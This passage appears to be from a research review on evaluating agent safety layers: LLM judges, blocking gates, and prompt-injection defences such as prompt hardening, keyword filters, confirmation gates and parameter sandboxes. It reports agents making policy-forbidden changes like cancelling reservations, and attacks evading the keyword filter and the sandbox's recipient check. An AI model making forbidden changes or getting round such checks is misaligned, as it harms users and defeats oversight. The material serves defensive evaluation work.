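The GPT-4.1-mini judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice, but it agreed with benchmark scoring on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that benchmark scoring marked as failures.

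Two people then labelled 120 runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict. In 11 of these, the agent had changed the database when it should have refused, for instance by cancelling a reservation when the policy did not allow it.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people on task success | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | 82% | 0 | 9 |
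| Commitment check | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 62% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |

The smaller judge may have marked incorrect conversations as correct because they were polite. The policy made the stronger judge so strict that it marked most of the correct runs as failures.

The commitment check's perfect score on the 11 runs with forbidden changes is weak evidence of its accuracy. A run counts among the 11 only if the answer key called for no change and one occurred, which is what the check tests. People found 53 runs in which the agent's decision about a change was wrong, and the check caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, a change was due and the agent made one, but got the details or timing wrong. Benchmark scoring caught 40 of the 53. It can miss violations that don't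 show in the final database, and Im cites a study of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of state-changing calls broke the policy although the final state was right.

Compliance with the written policy was hardest to judge. Labelling every run compliant would have matched the human labels about 69% of the time, and none of the main evaluators did better. The two people who labelled the runs agreed on only 74% of them, even after discussing the criteria. Two papers could therefore report quite different safe success rates for the same runs.

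### Why these gates had no clear effect

Im also tested three gates by adding them one at a time. The first checked the evidence for a change but let the change proceed regardless. The second sent objections back to the agent for up to two revisions, then let the last version proceed. Only the third could block a change, by ending the run.

Without gates, forbidden changes occurred in 58 of 300 airline runs but only two of 240 retail runs, so the retail gates had almost nothing to prevent. With all three gates, the clearest improvement was for GPT-4.1-mini on airline tasks, where eleven forbidden changes occurred only without the gates and four only with them. That difference could easily be chance. The gates seemed to do harm for GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, where seventeen runs had the right outcome on the commitment check only without gates and four only with them. That difference was also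 not significant after correction for the number of tests.

The records of two failed retail runs show a fault in the checking model's input. The input included only the first 800 characters of each message, and only the last 20 messages, or the last eight if the extract grew too long. In one run, the order's status began at character 950, so the input did not show that the order was still pending. The checking model rejected a legitimate change five times, and the gate ended the run. In the other, the extract left out the message in which the customer had proved her identity, and the agent gave up after three rejections.

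About 59% of retail tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% of airline results, so the fault may explain much of the harm. Im did not check this by repairing the fault and repeating the test. These gates had no measurable benefit as built, but we can infer little from that about gates that can read the evidence they need.

### Two zeros with different causes

An attack success rate of zero is also hard to interpret without knowing what stopped the attacks. Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, tested four defences on a small agent that uses the model DeepSeek-chat:

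- **Prompt hardening** tells the model to ignore instructions in outside content.
- **A keyword filter** blocks text that contains words such as "transfer" or "delete".
- **A confirmation gate** allows a risky call only if the platform has recorded the user's confirmation. Text that merely claims confirmation has no effect.
- **A parameter sandbox** checks the call's arguments, for example against a list of permitted recipients.

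Each configuration was tested on 30 malicious scenarios with 12 versions of the attack, plus 20 harmless tasks. An attack counted as successful only if it actually changed something, such as the balance in a ledger.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmful calls the model proposed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 49.2% | 100% |
| Prompt hardening | 0% | 21.9% | 0% |
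| Keyword filter | 20.0% | 49.2% | 100% |
| Hardening and filter | 0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Confirmation gate | 0% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Parameter sandbox | 6.7% | 49.4% | 100% |
| Gate and sandbox | 0% | 49.7% | 100% |

Under prompt hardening, the model still proposed harmful calls, but none took effect because it left their arguments empty or incomplete. That result depends on how one model behaves. The confirmation gate refused complete calls that would otherwise have worked, because the platform had no record of a confirmation. An attacker cannot create that record by persuading the model.

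When attackers rewrote their text after each failure, their success rate against the keyword filter reached 83.3% after seven rounds but stayed at zero against both prompt hardening and the confirmation gate. Yin tried specifically to break prompt hardening and failed. The expectation that prompt hardening is more fragile than the gate is therefore based mainly on how each defence works.

The sample also limits what we can conclude from seeing no successful attacks. If the 360 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.8% with 95% confidence. But if all 12 versions of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 30 independent attempts, and the limit is closer to 10%. Both limits apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

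Neither defended agent kept its zero attack success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in 4.3% of runs with no defence, 1.9% with hardening and the filter, and 0.5% with the gate and sandbox. The difference between the two defended agents was borderline statistically significant. The three attacks that succeeded against the gate and sandbox were all password changes, which passed because the gate's rule checked recipients and a password change has none. In AgentDojo's other three domains, the gate and sandbox gave no clear improvement over no defence.

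The utility ranking also reversed. Hardening and the filter, which had completed none of the harmless tasks in the first test, reached 87.7% utility here. The gate and sandbox reached 79.7%, partly because a user asked to pay a new landlord whose account was not on the permitted list. The benchmark had given the landlord the attacker's account number, so a fixed list had to either block the rent or let the attacks through. Structural defences thus have more predictable limits, but they guarantee protection only for the tools, fields and recipients the developer has listed.

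### How certain the findings are

Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine. Each claim starts at High and drops one level for each of four possible problems: weak studies, conflicting results, settings unlike real use, and too little data. A rating of Very Low means the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one.

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
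|---|---|---|
| No agent tested scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | One study of 16 agents | Moderate |
| Models write well-formed temporal formulas over 90% of the time | At least four studies | Moderate |
| 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL have the right meaning | One benchmark | Very Low |
| Enforcing temporal rules gives full conformance in closed domains | Two studies | Very Low |
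| Checking a workflow graph finds structural defects in under a second | One study | Very Low |
| Probabilistic monitoring warns up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | One study | Very Low |
| Enforcement reduces safe success | One study | Very Low |
| A model's criticism of its own plans improves them by about 20% | One study | Very Low |
| Proofs with the verifier Dafny succeed 86% of the time | One study | Very Low |

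The grades are lenient because GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low, two levels below High. From there, both Moderate claims would also end at Very Low. The only source for the claim that enforcement reduces safe success is *The Verifier Tax*, but safe success in that study was as low or lower without a verifier in every setting. The study does support the weaker claim that blocking most violations need not produce many safe successes.

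None of the nine claims is about layers used in combination. The main measurements of combinations are those for Soteria, Tether, the merged monitors on a military planning agent, and Yin's confirmation gate and sandbox. Each of these also rests on a single study, in which the designers of the defence tested it themselves. The criteria of Dantas and colleagues lower a rating by one level for a single study and by another for a simulated or narrow setting, so none of these results could rate above Low.

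### Separating the contribution of each layer

Existing tests make it easy to credit one layer with another's effect. Yin argues that the sandbox complements the confirmation gate, but in the first test the gate alone stopped every attack, leaving none for the sandbox to stop. Soteria's test has a similar gap because it never ran the monitor without a plan.

A better test would run every useful combination of proof, rules and monitor on the same tasks. Since a proof alone enforces nothing, there are seven configurations:

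| | Draft policy | Proved policy |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 1 | same as 1 |
| Rules only | 2 | 3 |
| Monitor only | 4 | 5 |
| Rules and monitor | 6 | 7 |

The difference between configurations 6 and 7 measures what the proof adds to the other two layers, and the difference between 3 and 7 measures what the monitor adds to proved rules. Both comparisons matter because a layer may help a great deal alone but hardly at all when combined with the others.

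Evaluators have to run the agent live in every configuration, using the same model and repeating the runs several times, because each gate changes what the agent tries next. Attackers should adapt to each configuration separately. Someone other than the gate's developers should label the violations, because a gate measured against its own rules will always look perfect. Ray also wants evaluators to state which facts the gate treats as trustworthy, the target rates of misses and false blocks, and whether the agent can see that the gate blocked it.

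A researcher needs about 1,470 independent tasks per configuration to detect a rise in safe success from 60% to 65% with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level. By comparison, τ-bench has 50 airline tasks. Running the same tasks in every configuration reduces the number needed, because the comparison then depends only on tasks whose outcome changes between configurations.
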